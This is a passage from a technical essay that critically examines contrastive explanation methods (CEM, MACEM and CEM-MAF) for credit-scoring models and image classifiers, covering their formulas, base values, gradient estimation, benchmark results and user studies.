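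*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) differs on some of these points. It treats the average time on file as fixed, but allows changes to the number of satisfactory accounts, the revolving burden and the number of accounts that have ever been 60 days late. Fixing the average time on file makes sense if the question is what a person can do this month. Allowing the number of late accounts to change is harder to defend, since nobody can undo a late payment, although old records may eventually drop out of a report.

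By these lists, the PN for applicant 1272 contains one feature that the applicant cannot change, one that the lists disagree about and one that takes time to build up. If the risk estimate had been held fixed during the search, CEM would have had to find other changes that lead to approval, if any exist.

Credit features depend on each other, so limiting each one separately is not enough. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) adds joint constraints to the FICO data, such as one linking the number of instalment accounts to the number with a balance. These constraints rule out suggestions that an applicant could not follow, but the remaining suggestions are not necessarily good advice.

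### The model or the applicant

The tutorial anticipates part of this criticism. It cautions that the explanation describes what the model would do for this applicant and need not match the intuitive meaning of the features, and that the model may need debugging if the explanation is unacceptable.

This is a fair defence of the PN as a report on the network, which does give a high score to someone with 21.4 satisfactory accounts out of 19. But debugging the network would not necessarily remove the odd profile. Any model that rewards satisfactory accounts could produce one, even if it scores real applicants sensibly, because CEM tests it on combinations that do not occur.

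The same tutorial includes a logistic rule regression that hardly needs such a search, because it adds up 36 simple terms, such as a penalty when the average account is no older than 52 months. It classifies 72.6 per cent of test applicants correctly (1,792 of 2,468), compared with 72.2 per cent (1,783) for the network. Revolving burden, the factor that CEM could not include in its explanation, has the third-largest coefficient in the regression.

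An even simpler model in the tutorial has only two rules and an accuracy of 69.7 per cent. It refuses applicants with a risk score of at most 75 if they have 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts, and those with a score of at most 72 if they have more. Applicant 1272 has a score of 65 and 17 satisfactory accounts, so approval would require a score of 76, or a score of 73 and one more satisfactory account. This contrast explains the two-rule model rather than the network, and it still relies on the risk score, but it gives exact thresholds without a search.

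IBM also chose readable rules for its entry in FICO's competition. According to Arya and colleagues, the entry had two rules with three conditions each and was 72 per cent accurate, compared with about 74 per cent for the best models. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70 per cent of the score and their speed for 30 per cent, and IBM's entry came first. The test favours models that people can work through by hand, but it does at least measure understanding, unlike the experts' approval of the invoice explanations.

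On the FICO data, accuracy is a weak argument for keeping a network. A bank may still have reasons to keep one, for instance if it is clearly more accurate on the bank's own data.

### Weights and safety margins

Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, tried a different approach on the same data. They used ordinary counterfactuals, which can lower a debt as easily as raise a score, and needed only the model's outputs. Their search minimises

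$$\lambda\,\big(\hat f(x')-y'\big)^2+\sum_j \theta_j\,\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j},$$

where $x$ is the application, $x'$ the altered version, $\hat f(x')$ the model's output for it and $y'$ the output they want. $\mathrm{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature $j$ typically varies, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reaching the desired output. The weights $\theta_j$ make some features cheaper to change than others.

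They tested two ways of choosing the weights. One favours the features that best separate good from bad applicants across the whole dataset. The other favours the features in which the refused applicant differs from the 20 most similar applicants who got the desired result. The table gives the average number of features per explanation over 5,000 applications.

| Model | No weights | Weights by importance | Weights by similar applicants |
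|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |

Weighting by importance made explanations 11.2 per cent shorter on average, but the choice of model affected their length far more. Explanations for the neural network required almost six times as many changes as those for gradient boosting, which was also the most accurate of the four models, at 74 per cent.

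Shorter explanations are not necessarily more useful. Weights based on importance favour the features that best predict repayment, which on these data probably include the risk score, and applicants cannot change that score directly. Weights based on similar applicants come closer to reflecting what people in the same position did differently, but a difference between two people does not prove that one could become like the other. Mc Grath and colleagues did not test either version on people.

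Their other proposal, the "positive counterfactual", is for approved applicants. It changes an approved application until the model is undecided, at a probability of 0.5. This answers the question "How much was I accepted by?" by showing how far the listed values could worsen before the approval is at risk. Someone planning to take on more debt could use it as a safety margin.

For applicant 9, the PP instead identifies three features that are enough for approval when every other feature is at its lowest value. It does not show whether the applicant would still be approved if the risk score fell from 74 to 70 and everything else stayed the same. For an approved customer, the positive counterfactual seems more practical than the PP, because it starts from the person's real circumstances.

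### CEM in benchmarks on credit data

Two applicants are too few to show how CEM performs in general. In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) compared it with ten other methods, treating it only as a way to find counterfactuals. Their credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, covers 150,000 people and 11 features, and the model predicts whether a person will get into financial distress within two years. The researchers declared age a fixed feature. The table shows some of the results for a neural network.

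| Method | Success rate | Unnecessary changes | Violations (age changed) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 1.00 | 5.46 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| CEM with autoencoder | 1.00 | 8.40 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 6.64 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Wachter | 1.00 | 6.56 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals at once, Growing Spheres samples points at random at increasing distances from the input, and Wachter uses plain gradient search. To count unnecessary changes, the researchers reset one feature at a time to its original value and checked whether the new decision still held.

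CEM always changed the decision, and it had the smallest sum of absolute changes among the methods that ignore links between features. Yet more than five of its changes per person were individually unnecessary. It probably altered many features slightly, which keeps the sum small but makes a poor list of reasons. It also changed the person's age in about two thirds of cases, because it cannot hold a feature fixed.

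Adding the autoencoder made the counterfactuals more typical of people whom the model approves, but increased the number of unnecessary changes from 5.46 to 8.40. It had a similar effect on the digits, where it thickened the strokes.

El Zini, Mansour and Awad (2023), in *CEnt*, used the same software on four datasets, including the FICO data, and got much worse results. They report that CEM's success rate could fall below 40 per cent. They also report that a group of methods that includes CEM could make up to 20 unnecessary changes on the FICO data, which has only 21 features in their version. They tested 100 people per dataset, half from each class, and used different networks from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, so the models or settings may explain the gap as much as CEM does.

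El Zini and colleagues also point out that a very small change to the input can be a sign of failure, since it often leaves the decision the same. Results in *FCx* support this. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) tested CEM on census and law-school data rather than credit data. It changed the fewest features on all four datasets, but changed the decision in only 55 to 87 per cent of cases. On one census dataset it changed an average of 0.55 features per person, so at least 45 per cent of those explanations must have changed nothing.

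*CARLA* and *CEnt* disagree about whether CEM reliably changes a credit decision, but agree that many of its changes can be unnecessary. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such disagreements by standardizing the data splits, models and measures for 14 methods and 18 datasets. Its library includes both CEM and the FICO data, but its main comparison of methods for single decisions omits CEM. That comparison does include the prototype-guided method, which was faster than CEM on digits but was the slowest of the seven methods in it, taking 474 seconds on average.

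## Credit models that can only be queried

The FICO tutorial explains a small neural network whose gradients the software can compute. Many credit models have no gradients, and a bank that rents a model from another company may not be able to look inside it. Dhurandhar and colleagues designed MACEM for both situations. It needs only the class probabilities a model returns, so it also works for decision trees and forests.

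Experts in finance, health care, manufacturing and utilities reportedly wanted to explain models on a private cloud by querying them. They were moving away from LIME, which fits a simple proxy model around the input, because it did not meet their regulatory standards.

### Starting from the whole application

MACEM keeps CEM's class term, elastic net and FISTA search, but measures everything against a list $b$ of base values. A PP lies no farther from the base values than the input does, and a PN lies no nearer. If $x$ is the altered application, the two searches minimise

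$$c\,f_\kappa^{\mathrm{pos}}+\beta\|x-b\|_1+\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{(PP)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c\,f_\kappa^{\mathrm{neg}}+\beta\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2\quad\text{(PN)}.$$

An optional extra term favours applications that are common in the data, but Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out of their tests.

MACEM starts both searches at the original application, as CEM does for a PN. For a PP, CEM starts from a blank input and adds features until the class appears, while MACEM moves the application's features to their base values. The complete application is itself a valid PP, though not a sparse one, so a PP always exists.

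If the user supplies no base values, MACEM uses the median of each numerical feature and the mode (the most frequent value) of each categorical one. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because extreme values hardly affect it and it is zero for a feature that is mostly zero. They choose the mode because they expect rare values to be more informative, such as a cancer diagnosis in a set of health records where most people do not have cancer.

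### A median is not an absence

These arguments show that the median is typical, but not that a feature with the median value is absent. Someone with a median income still has an income, and a model may rely on it heavily.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on datasets including German Credit. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features, 13 of them categorical, and labels each borrower a good or bad risk. The loans range from 250 to 18,424 marks, with a median of 2,320, according to Raco's *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*.

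*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the MACEM paper, includes a decision tree for these data. One branch splits applicants by loan size, at about 12,500 marks if the tree's scale runs from the smallest loan to the largest. Of the 15 training borrowers above the split, 14 were bad risks.

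Suppose an applicant in this branch asks for 13,000 marks to buy furniture, with low instalments. The tree refuses the application but would approve it for 12,500 marks. No PN can include this change, because it moves the amount closer to the median. The same problem arose with the debts of refused applicant 1272, and switching from lowest values to medians does not solve it.

Using medians changes who gets an empty PP. In the FICO tutorial, the network probably classified the blank profile as "Bad", which would give refused applicants empty PPs. In the printed German Credit tree, an applicant with the median or mode for every feature reaches a leaf where 197 of 207 borrowers were good risks. The tree approves this typical applicant, so refused applicants get a non-empty PP and every approved applicant's sparsest PP is empty. An empty PP is reasonable for approved applicants, since it means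 they needed nothing unusual to be approved.

A base value taken from the data also depends on correct labels. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, reports "severe errors" in the coding of the popular version. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the example of the foreign-worker feature, whose values are reversed, so fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers appear to be German.

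In the corrected data, according to Raco, the most common value for the checking account, code 4, means a balance of at least 200 marks. If code 4 is MACEM's base value, which is meant to represent absence, it would then represent the accounts with the highest balances. The popular release labels code 4 "no checking account", which would seem ideal for a base value because it describes an absence.

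### Estimating slopes from random directions

MACEM estimates the gradient by trial. It picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, moves the input a small distance $\mu$ in that direction, and measures the change in the score. It does this for $q$ directions and averages the results:

$$\hat\nabla f(x)=\frac{d}{q\mu}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\mu u_j)-f(x)\big]\,u_j ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features.

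The three-feature classifier from the hand-worked example has the gradient $(4,\,2,\,-6)$. An estimate from a single direction can be badly wrong. For example, $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ gives $(-4.3,\,0,\,-5.8)$, which has the wrong sign for the first feature. The directions $(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$ and $(0,\,1,\,0)$ give $(16.3,\,0,\,-12.2)$ and $(0,\,6,\,0)$. The average of all three estimates is exactly $(4,\,2,\,-6)$, because the directions are at right angles and the score is linear. Random directions usually aren't at right angles, so averaging their estimates only approximates the gradient.

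The formula above comes from *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018), which Dhurandhar and colleagues cite. The formula in the MACEM paper divides the difference in brackets by $\mu$ a second time. With $\mu=0.01$, this would give $(400,\,200,\,-600)$ for the same classifier, which is 100 times too large. The extra $\mu$ is almost certainly a misprint, because the error bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues state next holds only if the formula divides by $\mu$ once. It also appears in the 2018 version, and anyone who programs the method from either paper needs to remove it.

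The bound on the average squared error is

$$O\!\left(\frac{q+d}{q}\right)\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+O(\mu^2L^2d^2),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. The second part shrinks with $\mu$, but Liu and colleagues warn that if $\mu$ is too small, noise in the system can hide the change in the score.

For a linear score, the average squared error is exactly $(d-1)/q$ times the squared length of the gradient. Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 directions, so the typical error is about 62 per cent of the gradient's length for German Credit, which has 20 features, and almost ten times its length for their largest dataset, which has 4,869.

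With few features, it is better to change one at a time. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) recommends this once the number of evaluations reaches the number of features, because the error is lower. For German Credit, this would take 21 queries per step, compared with 51 for the random directions, and the estimate would be exact for a linear score. Random directions make sense when there are thousands of features and changing each one separately would take too many queries. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) describes the same trade-off between low variance and the number of queries.

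Dhurandhar and colleagues ran each search for 100 steps, so one list requires at least 5,000 queries, and a PP and a PN together at least 10,000. Such counts are not unusual for methods that rely on queries. IBM's *Explaining transactions*, a guide to the company's model-monitoring product Watson OpenScale, gives 5,000 altered inputs as typical for one LIME explanation.

The Alibi library estimates gradients numerically by changing one feature at a time. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* demonstrates this on flower measurements with a logistic regression, a smooth model with only four features. Each step takes two predictions per feature, so a model with 20 features needs 40 predictions per step. With Alibi's default of 1,000 steps for each of ten values of $c$, one explanation would need 400,000 predictions, although the software can send them in batches.

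Alibi can also use medians or means as no-information values, though Seldon, its developer, calls this naive. Seldon considers its version of CEM most suitable for images and for tables without categorical features, which excludes most of the features in German Credit because they are categorical.

### Why trees are hard to search

A decision tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same score, so its gradient is zero inside each leaf and the score jumps at the boundaries. The error bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually, so it does not apply to trees, even though MACEM was built for them.

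An applicant who has an overdrawn account but has repaid existing credits on time might request 3,000 marks for a new car, with low instalments. In the printed tree, this applicant reaches a leaf with 24 bad and 23 good borrowers, and is refused by a majority of one. If the loan were for any other purpose, the same applicant would reach a leaf where 90 of 127 borrowers were good risks.

Small changes to the loan or the applicant's age do not change the score. If $\mu$ is 0.01 on features scaled from 0 to 1, every difference in the formula is zero for this applicant, and so is the estimated gradient. The search for a PN therefore never moves, even though a PN exists.

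A larger $\mu$ can help because the formula estimates the gradient of a smoothed score, the average over a ball of radius $\mu$ around the input, and averaging turns a sudden jump into a slope. But a large ball can mix the effects of several splits. Dhurandhar and colleagues do not report the value of $\mu$ they used. A forest of 100 trees has more and smaller jumps, so a random direction is more likely to cross one, but its score is still flat between them.

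The dataset with 4,869 features is a harder case. A tree of depth five can test at most 31 of them, and a random direction typically changes each feature by only about a seventieth of $\mu$. Most directions would not move any feature across a split threshold unless $\mu$ were very large.

Dhurandhar and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They note that most early moves do not change the class, so there are fewer candidates for a PN than for a PP, and suggest this is one reason their PNs scored lower in some tests.

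A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so anyone who can see the tree can check them all. When a model is hidden, Artelt and Hammer mention that one can instead train a small decision tree around the input and derive the contrastive explanation from that. This avoids the flat gradient but brings back the proxy model that the industry experts had wanted to avoid.

### Turning categories into numbers

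A search by small steps also needs an order for categories such as the purpose of a loan. MACEM's frequency map orders them by rarity. If $c_j$ is the number of times category $j$ occurs and $c_{\max}$ is the highest count, the category's position is

$$r_j=\frac{c_{\max}-c_j}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

For three categories that occur 11, 6 and 1 times, the positions are $0/10=0$, $5/10=0.5$ and $10/10=1$. The most common category is at 0, the base value. Before each query, MACEM rounds the current position to the nearest category, so any position between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the middle category.

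The formula divides by $c_{\max}-1$ rather than by the difference between the highest and lowest counts so that almost equally common categories stay close together. Dhurandhar and colleagues give the example of two categories with counts of 50 and 49. Their formula puts them at 0 and 0.02, whereas dividing by the difference would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

The next table applies the formula to loan purposes in German Credit, using Raco's counts and the labels of the popular release. (The labels are another casualty of the coding errors, since Raco assigns new cars to a different code.)

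| Purpose | Loans | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Radio or television | 280 | 0 |
| New car | 234 | 0.16 |
| Furniture or equipment | 181 | 0.35 |
| Used car | 103 | 0.63 |
| Business | 97 | 0.66 |
| Education | 50 | 0.82 |
| Repairs | 22 | 0.92 |
| Domestic appliances | 12 | 0.96 |
| Other | 12 | 0.96 |
| Retraining | 9 | 0.97 |

Used cars are next to business loans and far from new cars. Domestic appliances and "other" share a position, so a value rounded to that position could mean either.

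For the applicant who wants a new car, the nearest PN changes the purpose to furniture, so the explanation would be that the bank refused the loan because it was not for furniture. The tree would also approve a loan for a television, and that category is slightly closer, but a PN may not move towards the base value.

The frequency map can also distort the gradient estimate. Both neighbours of "new car" lead to approval, so random moves in the two directions largely cancel out. The boundary with television is closer, so the average slope points towards television, but the restriction on PNs blocks the search in that direction.

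Ordering values by rarity makes sense for some features. In German Credit, 907 of 1,000 borrowers have no co-applicant or guarantor, so having one is an addition in the ordinary sense. But one loan purpose is not the absence of another, and how common each purpose is depends on what the bank's customers wanted loans for. If more people borrowed for used cars next year, the possible explanations would change even if the model stayed the same.

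Simplex sampling, the other approach in the MACEM paper, does not require the categories to be ordered. Each category gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model cannot process an application that is 70 per cent "new car" and 30 per cent "furniture", so MACEM draws one category at a time, using the weights as probabilities, and averages the model's scores. The average changes smoothly with the weights even if the model is a tree, which solves the problem of flat scores for categorical features.

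Every evaluation becomes an average over several samples, so the search needs more queries. With ten samples per evaluation, one search would take about 50,000 queries instead of 5,000. German Credit would also grow from 20 features to 61, because each category in use would get its own column.

The definition of a PN does not carry over well either. If it is applied column by column, the weight of an applicant's current category cannot fall unless that category is the mode, so an applicant borrowing for a new car could never switch to furniture. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that simplex sampling has a stronger theoretical basis, but they used the frequency map in their experiments because it is faster and more general.

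### A refused German Credit applicant

Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate MACEM with an applicant who was refused a loan by a decision tree. According to the pertinent positive, the tree would still refuse the loan if the applicant needed no co-applicant and had less credit card debt. According to the pertinent negative, it would approve the loan if the applicant had more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

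This PP is easier to use than the one for applicant 9, because it identifies changes that would make no difference. This way of reading a PP also differs from the one Dhurandhar and colleagues use in their numerical tests. They rank a PP's features by how far each remains from its base value, so a co-applicant changed to "none" would have no importance.

Like the loan example, IBM's OpenScale presents pertinent positives as the largest changes that leave the outcome the same. It gives the highest importance to the features that change most, which it describes as those the model is least sensitive to. A customer who did not know this could easily think the model is most sensitive to them.

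The example does not match the German Credit data, which has no feature for credit card debt and no applicants with zero dependants. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) lists only the values 1 and 2 for dependants, which the corrected release describes as codes for ranges of numbers. The base value is 1 because it is the more common value in the popular release, so a PN should not be able to reduce the number of dependants. The wording may be a loose paraphrase of the program's output, or the example may use other base values.

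### Tests on five datasets

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on German Credit, the FICO data, and datasets on astronomical objects, spinal conditions and the smell of molecules. The last of these has 4,869 features. For each dataset, they trained decision trees of depth five or less and forests of 100 trees on a random 75 per cent of the data, then explained predictions for the rest. They repeated this ten times.

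"Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data" compares MACEM with LIME, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight but produces no pertinent positives (PPs) or pertinent negatives (PNs). The paper therefore uses LIME's weights to construct substitutes. The substitute PP keeps the features with positive weights and sets those with negative weights to their base values. The substitute PN does the reverse.

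Besides validity, they measured a ranking score and a matching score. The ranking score is the correlation between a method's ranking of features and the ranking obtained by resetting features and recording the model's probability. The matching score is the percentage of the features in a reference PP or PN that the method also selects. The table gives the results for the two credit datasets, with MACEM first and LIME second.

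| Measure | German Credit, trees | German Credit, forests | FICO, trees | FICO, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid PPs (%) | 100 / 96.0 | 100 / 89.6 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 46.5 |
| Valid PNs (%) | 100 / 10.2 | 100 / 9.0 | 100 / 49.3 | 100 / 40.8 |
| PP ranking | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.09 |
| PN ranking | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| PP matching (%) | 83.7 / 69.0 | 71.3 / 30.7 | 79.1 / 79.0 | 89.9 / 33.6 |
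| PN matching (%) | 62.3 / 48.3 | 30.1 / 14.0 | 82.9 / 58.8 | 55.0 / 33.3 |

MACEM's validity was also 100 per cent on the other three datasets. As with the digits, this result is not very informative, because the search had already tested for validity. It is even less informative for PPs, since the unchanged application would also pass. The number of features left in each PP would be more useful, but Dhurandhar and colleagues do not report it.

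They say the result shows that any PP or PN MACEM returns is valid. It does not show how often the search for a PN returned nothing, which is the failure one would expect with trees.

The PN stand-ins were unlikely to work on German Credit because they move features towards their base values, whereas a PN has to move them away. The printed tree approves the typical applicant and most others, so making an approved applicant more typical will rarely lead to a refusal. MACEM could also query the model thousands of times until the class changed, while each stand-in was tried only once.

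A better rival would have been another search with the same number of queries, such as Growing Spheres from the *CARLA* benchmark.

The ranking score is a fairer comparison because it doesn't require LIME to produce a new application. MACEM did better in 19 of 20 comparisons across the five datasets, but on German Credit its lead was only 0.02 to 0.08. Its lead was larger on the FICO data, especially for forests, although a correlation of 0.29 for PPs is still low. However, the score suits MACEM because it resets features to the same base values MACEM uses.

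MACEM also did better in 19 of 20 comparisons on matching the reference explanations, but those references were not independent of MACEM. From the training examples that met the definition of a PP or PN, Dhurandhar and colleagues first chose those closest to the base values as references. Whenever MACEM's own result was closer, they used it instead, so in those cases they were comparing MACEM with itself.

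They also compared the explanations with the trees' actual decision paths. In more than 80 per cent of cases for German Credit and the smell data, the PPs consisted mostly of features near the top of the path and the PNs of features near the bottom. This makes sense because changing the last split on a path is often the easiest way to reach a different leaf. The applicant who wants a new car fits this pattern only partly. The PN changes only the purpose, which is the last split, but the sparsest PP includes the purpose as well as the checking account, which is the first split.

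### A finance expert's blind ratings

Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked a finance expert to judge 50 randomly chosen explanations as reasonable or not, without knowing which method had produced them. This is the number the expert accepted:

| Model and list | MACEM | LIME stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, PPs | 41 | 34 |
| Tree, PNs | 39 | 15 |
| Forest, PPs | 44 | 27 |
| Forest, PNs | 38 | 19 |

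The blinding makes this a better test than the one with invoices. The gap of seven PPs for the trees could still be chance. If the ratings were independent, two equally good methods would show a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. The other three gaps are too large to be chance, though they reflect one person's opinion. A neuroscientist who rated the smell explanations for trees gave similar results, accepting 43 PPs against 34 and 40 PNs against 18.

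The weakness of the stand-ins also affects the ratings for PNs. The expert was asked whether a change would alter the decision, and about 90 per cent of the LIME stand-ins for German Credit trees did not alter it. The expert never rated LIME's own output, which is a list of weights.

The expert's judgement also differed from the trees' behaviour. All of MACEM's PNs changed the tree's decision, but the expert found only 39 of 50 convincing. The expert also accepted 15 of 50 stand-ins (30 per cent), although only about 10 per cent worked. The ratings therefore measure whether an explanation agrees with a specialist's idea of credit risk. For the 11 PNs that the expert rejected, the ratings cannot show whether the tree had learned something odd or the search had crossed one of its boundaries in an odd way.

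## Faces, skin lesions and text

The IBM researchers changed the definition of an addition for colour photographs, because brightening a pixel does not always add something to the image. For text, which has no scale along which to add anything, they dropped the rule that a pertinent negative may only add.

### Adding a concept

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) define an addition as a change that increases some recognisable concept, such as makeup, without reducing any other. Their paper on monotonic attribute functions was later retitled *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*. Their method, CEM-MAF, needs two extra components. The first is a generative model $D$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a realistic image. The second is a set of attribute functions $g_i$, each of which returns a higher value when an image contains more of one concept.

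The search for a PN changes the code rather than the pixels, so every image it considers is one that the generative model can draw. This takes over the job of CEM's autoencoder term. If $z_0$ is the code of the original image $x_0$, the search minimises

$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x_0)-g_i(D(z)),0\}+\beta\|g(D(z))\|_1-c\min\{\text{lead},\kappa\}+\eta\|x_0-D(z)\|_2^2+\nu\|z_0-z\|_2^2 .$$

The first term penalises any loss of a concept, and the second is meant to keep the number of added concepts small. "Lead" is how many points higher the best other class scores than the original one, so the third term is CEM's class term. The last two terms keep the new image and its code close to the originals.

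For a PP, the software divides the image into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and looks for a few that are enough for the original class. A mask $M$ has one entry per segment, and $\delta$ is the image that remains after masking. The search minimises

$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(\delta)-g_i(x_0),0\}+\beta\|M\|_1-c\min\{\text{lead},\kappa\},$$

where "lead" now belongs to the original class. The first term discourages masks that make a new concept appear, for instance if a detector mistakes a blanked-out area for black hair. The masked segments still need some colour, so the problem of the base value remains for PPs.

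FISTA no longer works for the PN. Its soft threshold moves each entry of the perturbation towards zero, which is the right step only if the absolute-value penalty applies directly to those entries. Here the penalty applies to the detectors' outputs, which depend on the code through two neural networks. Luss and colleagues instead use subgradient descent, with 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$. Subgradient descent rarely brings a value to exactly zero, so someone has to decide how large an increase counts as an addition. In the PP problem the penalty applies directly to the mask, and they use ISTA, which is FISTA without momentum. They let the mask take values between 0 and 1, rank the segments by the result, and add them back in that order until the classifier outputs the original class.

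### A fringe that should have stayed

The first test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The classifier sorts faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. Luss and colleagues trained detectors for 11 other attributes, including high cheekbones, an oval face, heavy makeup, a fringe and four hair colours. They left out the attributes that define the classes, because using them to explain the classification would be circular.

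In one example, the PN adds high cheekbones to turn a young man who is not smiling into one who is. Adding makeup turns two men into women. The explanations are easy to read, but they can include only attributes that have detectors. In the first example, the mouth also widens into a closed-mouth smile, but the explanation includes only the cheekbones because there was no detector for smiling.

The reliability of an explanation also depends on how accurate its detectors are. In the 2020 text of the paper, Luss and colleagues report that the grey-hair detector was right on 93.5 per cent of test faces, but the oval-face detector on only 63.7 per cent. They use the lack of an oval face to explain why the classifier labels one woman as young and, in part, why it labels another as not smiling.

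Another PN turns a woman into a man by giving her hair a single colour and removing her fringe, although the definition forbids the removal. Luss and colleagues explain that the rule against removing concepts is a penalty, so the search can break it if the gain elsewhere is large enough, whereas CEM's projection enforces its rule strictly.

Their published settings make the penalty even weaker than this suggests. For faces, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 100. If the fringe detector's output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term rises by 80. But the second term penalises all the concepts in the new image, not just the added ones, so it falls by 80. These changes cancel, so the two terms add no net penalty for removing a concept, while the penalty for adding one is 100 per unit of detector output. Only the terms that keep the image and code close to the originals penalise a removal. Applying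 the second penalty only to increases would fix this.

### Lesions without labels

The second test used close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, such as melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole). These images have no attribute labels, so Luss and colleagues trained a generative model that represents each image with 32 numbers that vary as independently as possible. They chose ten of these numbers that seemed to control the lesion's size, roundness, darkness and the sharpness of its border.

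One PN makes a melanoma rounder, and the classifier then outputs "nevus". Another darkens a benign keratosis, a harmless growth, and the output becomes "melanoma". Luss and colleagues point out that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. They took their descriptions of the lesions from Healthline, a consumer health website, and report no judgements by dermatologists. As with the brain scans, agreement with known facts is weak evidence that an explanation describes this classifier.

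It is also doubtful that these PNs only add features. In the six printed examples, one lesion becomes darker and another lighter, and some become rounder while another becomes more oval. If a change in either direction can count as an addition, the add-only rule excludes nothing, and the PN is just a counterfactual with a realistic image.

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) notes that neither CEM nor CEM-MAF produces PNs on the boundary between two classes. A PN that adds makeup therefore adds enough to change the class, but more than the minimum needed. The increases for applicant 1272 were also larger than necessary.

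A third test compared CEM-MAF directly with CEM on small greyscale images of clothes and shoes. CEM turned a sneaker into a sandal by changing a few pixels, and Luss and colleagues could not see why. It found no PN for a pair of trousers. CEM-MAF turned the sneaker into an ankle boot by adding a heel and more fabric, and the trousers into a coat by adding sleeves and filling the gap between the legs. This supports the suspicion that CEM's results on digits are readable in good part because digits are simple.

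### How many segments are enough

Luss and colleagues compared their PPs with LIME and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map of the regions that affect the prediction most. They divided each photograph into 200 segments, counted how many each method selected, and checked whether the classifier still predicted the original class from those segments alone. The results changed considerably between the 2020 version and the final 2021 version.

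| Images and method | Segments, 2020 | Class kept, 2020 (%) | Segments, 2021 | Class kept, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, PP | 16.0 | 100 | 11.1 | 100 |
| Faces, LIME | 75.1 | 30 | 66.0 | 56.8 |
| Faces, Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 30 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Lesions, PP | 66.7 | 100 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Lesions, LIME | 108.3 | 100 | 79.3 | 98.9 |
| Lesions, Grad-CAM | 95.6 | 50 | 174 | 97.4 |

The later figures are more reliable because they come from at least 100 images per dataset. The earlier ones probably come from ten images, since every percentage is a multiple of ten. The settings also changed, including a much smaller margin κ, so the search for PPs could stop at fewer segments.

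The PPs' 100 per cent is again guaranteed, because the search adds segments until the model predicts the original class. The segment counts are more informative. On faces, the PPs were about a sixth the size of LIME's selections, which still failed to preserve the class in more than 40 per cent of cases. A reader could easily mistake LIME's highlighted segments for a sufficient set.

A very small PP can be a warning about the classifier. In the 2020 text, the PPs for nevi consisted of a single segment, which Luss and colleagues attribute to a heavy bias in the dataset. If the classifier outputs "nevus" for almost any image, very little of the image is needed to get that output, as with the blank invoice. They suggest looking for such PPs to find classifiers that should not be trusted yet.

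### What 200 people found useful

Luss and colleagues then ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 100 participants each. They admitted only people who worked in information technology. In each of 24 trials, a participant saw a face, the classifier's output and an explanation, and rated the explanation's usefulness on a five-point scale. The participant then saw a second explanation from a different method and rated how much it added to the first.

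In the first survey, which presented the PN and PP together, CEM-MAF scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM. The differences from Grad-CAM were statistically significant (p = 0.0018 for usefulness and p = 0.0006 for added value). In the second survey, which presented the PN and PP separately, participants rated PNs as more useful than PPs, and PPs as about as useful as Grad-CAM.

The PN had an advantage unrelated to contrast, because it came with words naming the change, while the other methods showed coloured segments that participants had to interpret. Luss and colleagues think this directness made the PNs seem most useful, and propose adding text to the other explanations. A fair test would compare "he is not wearing makeup" with an equally plain sentence about what is present.

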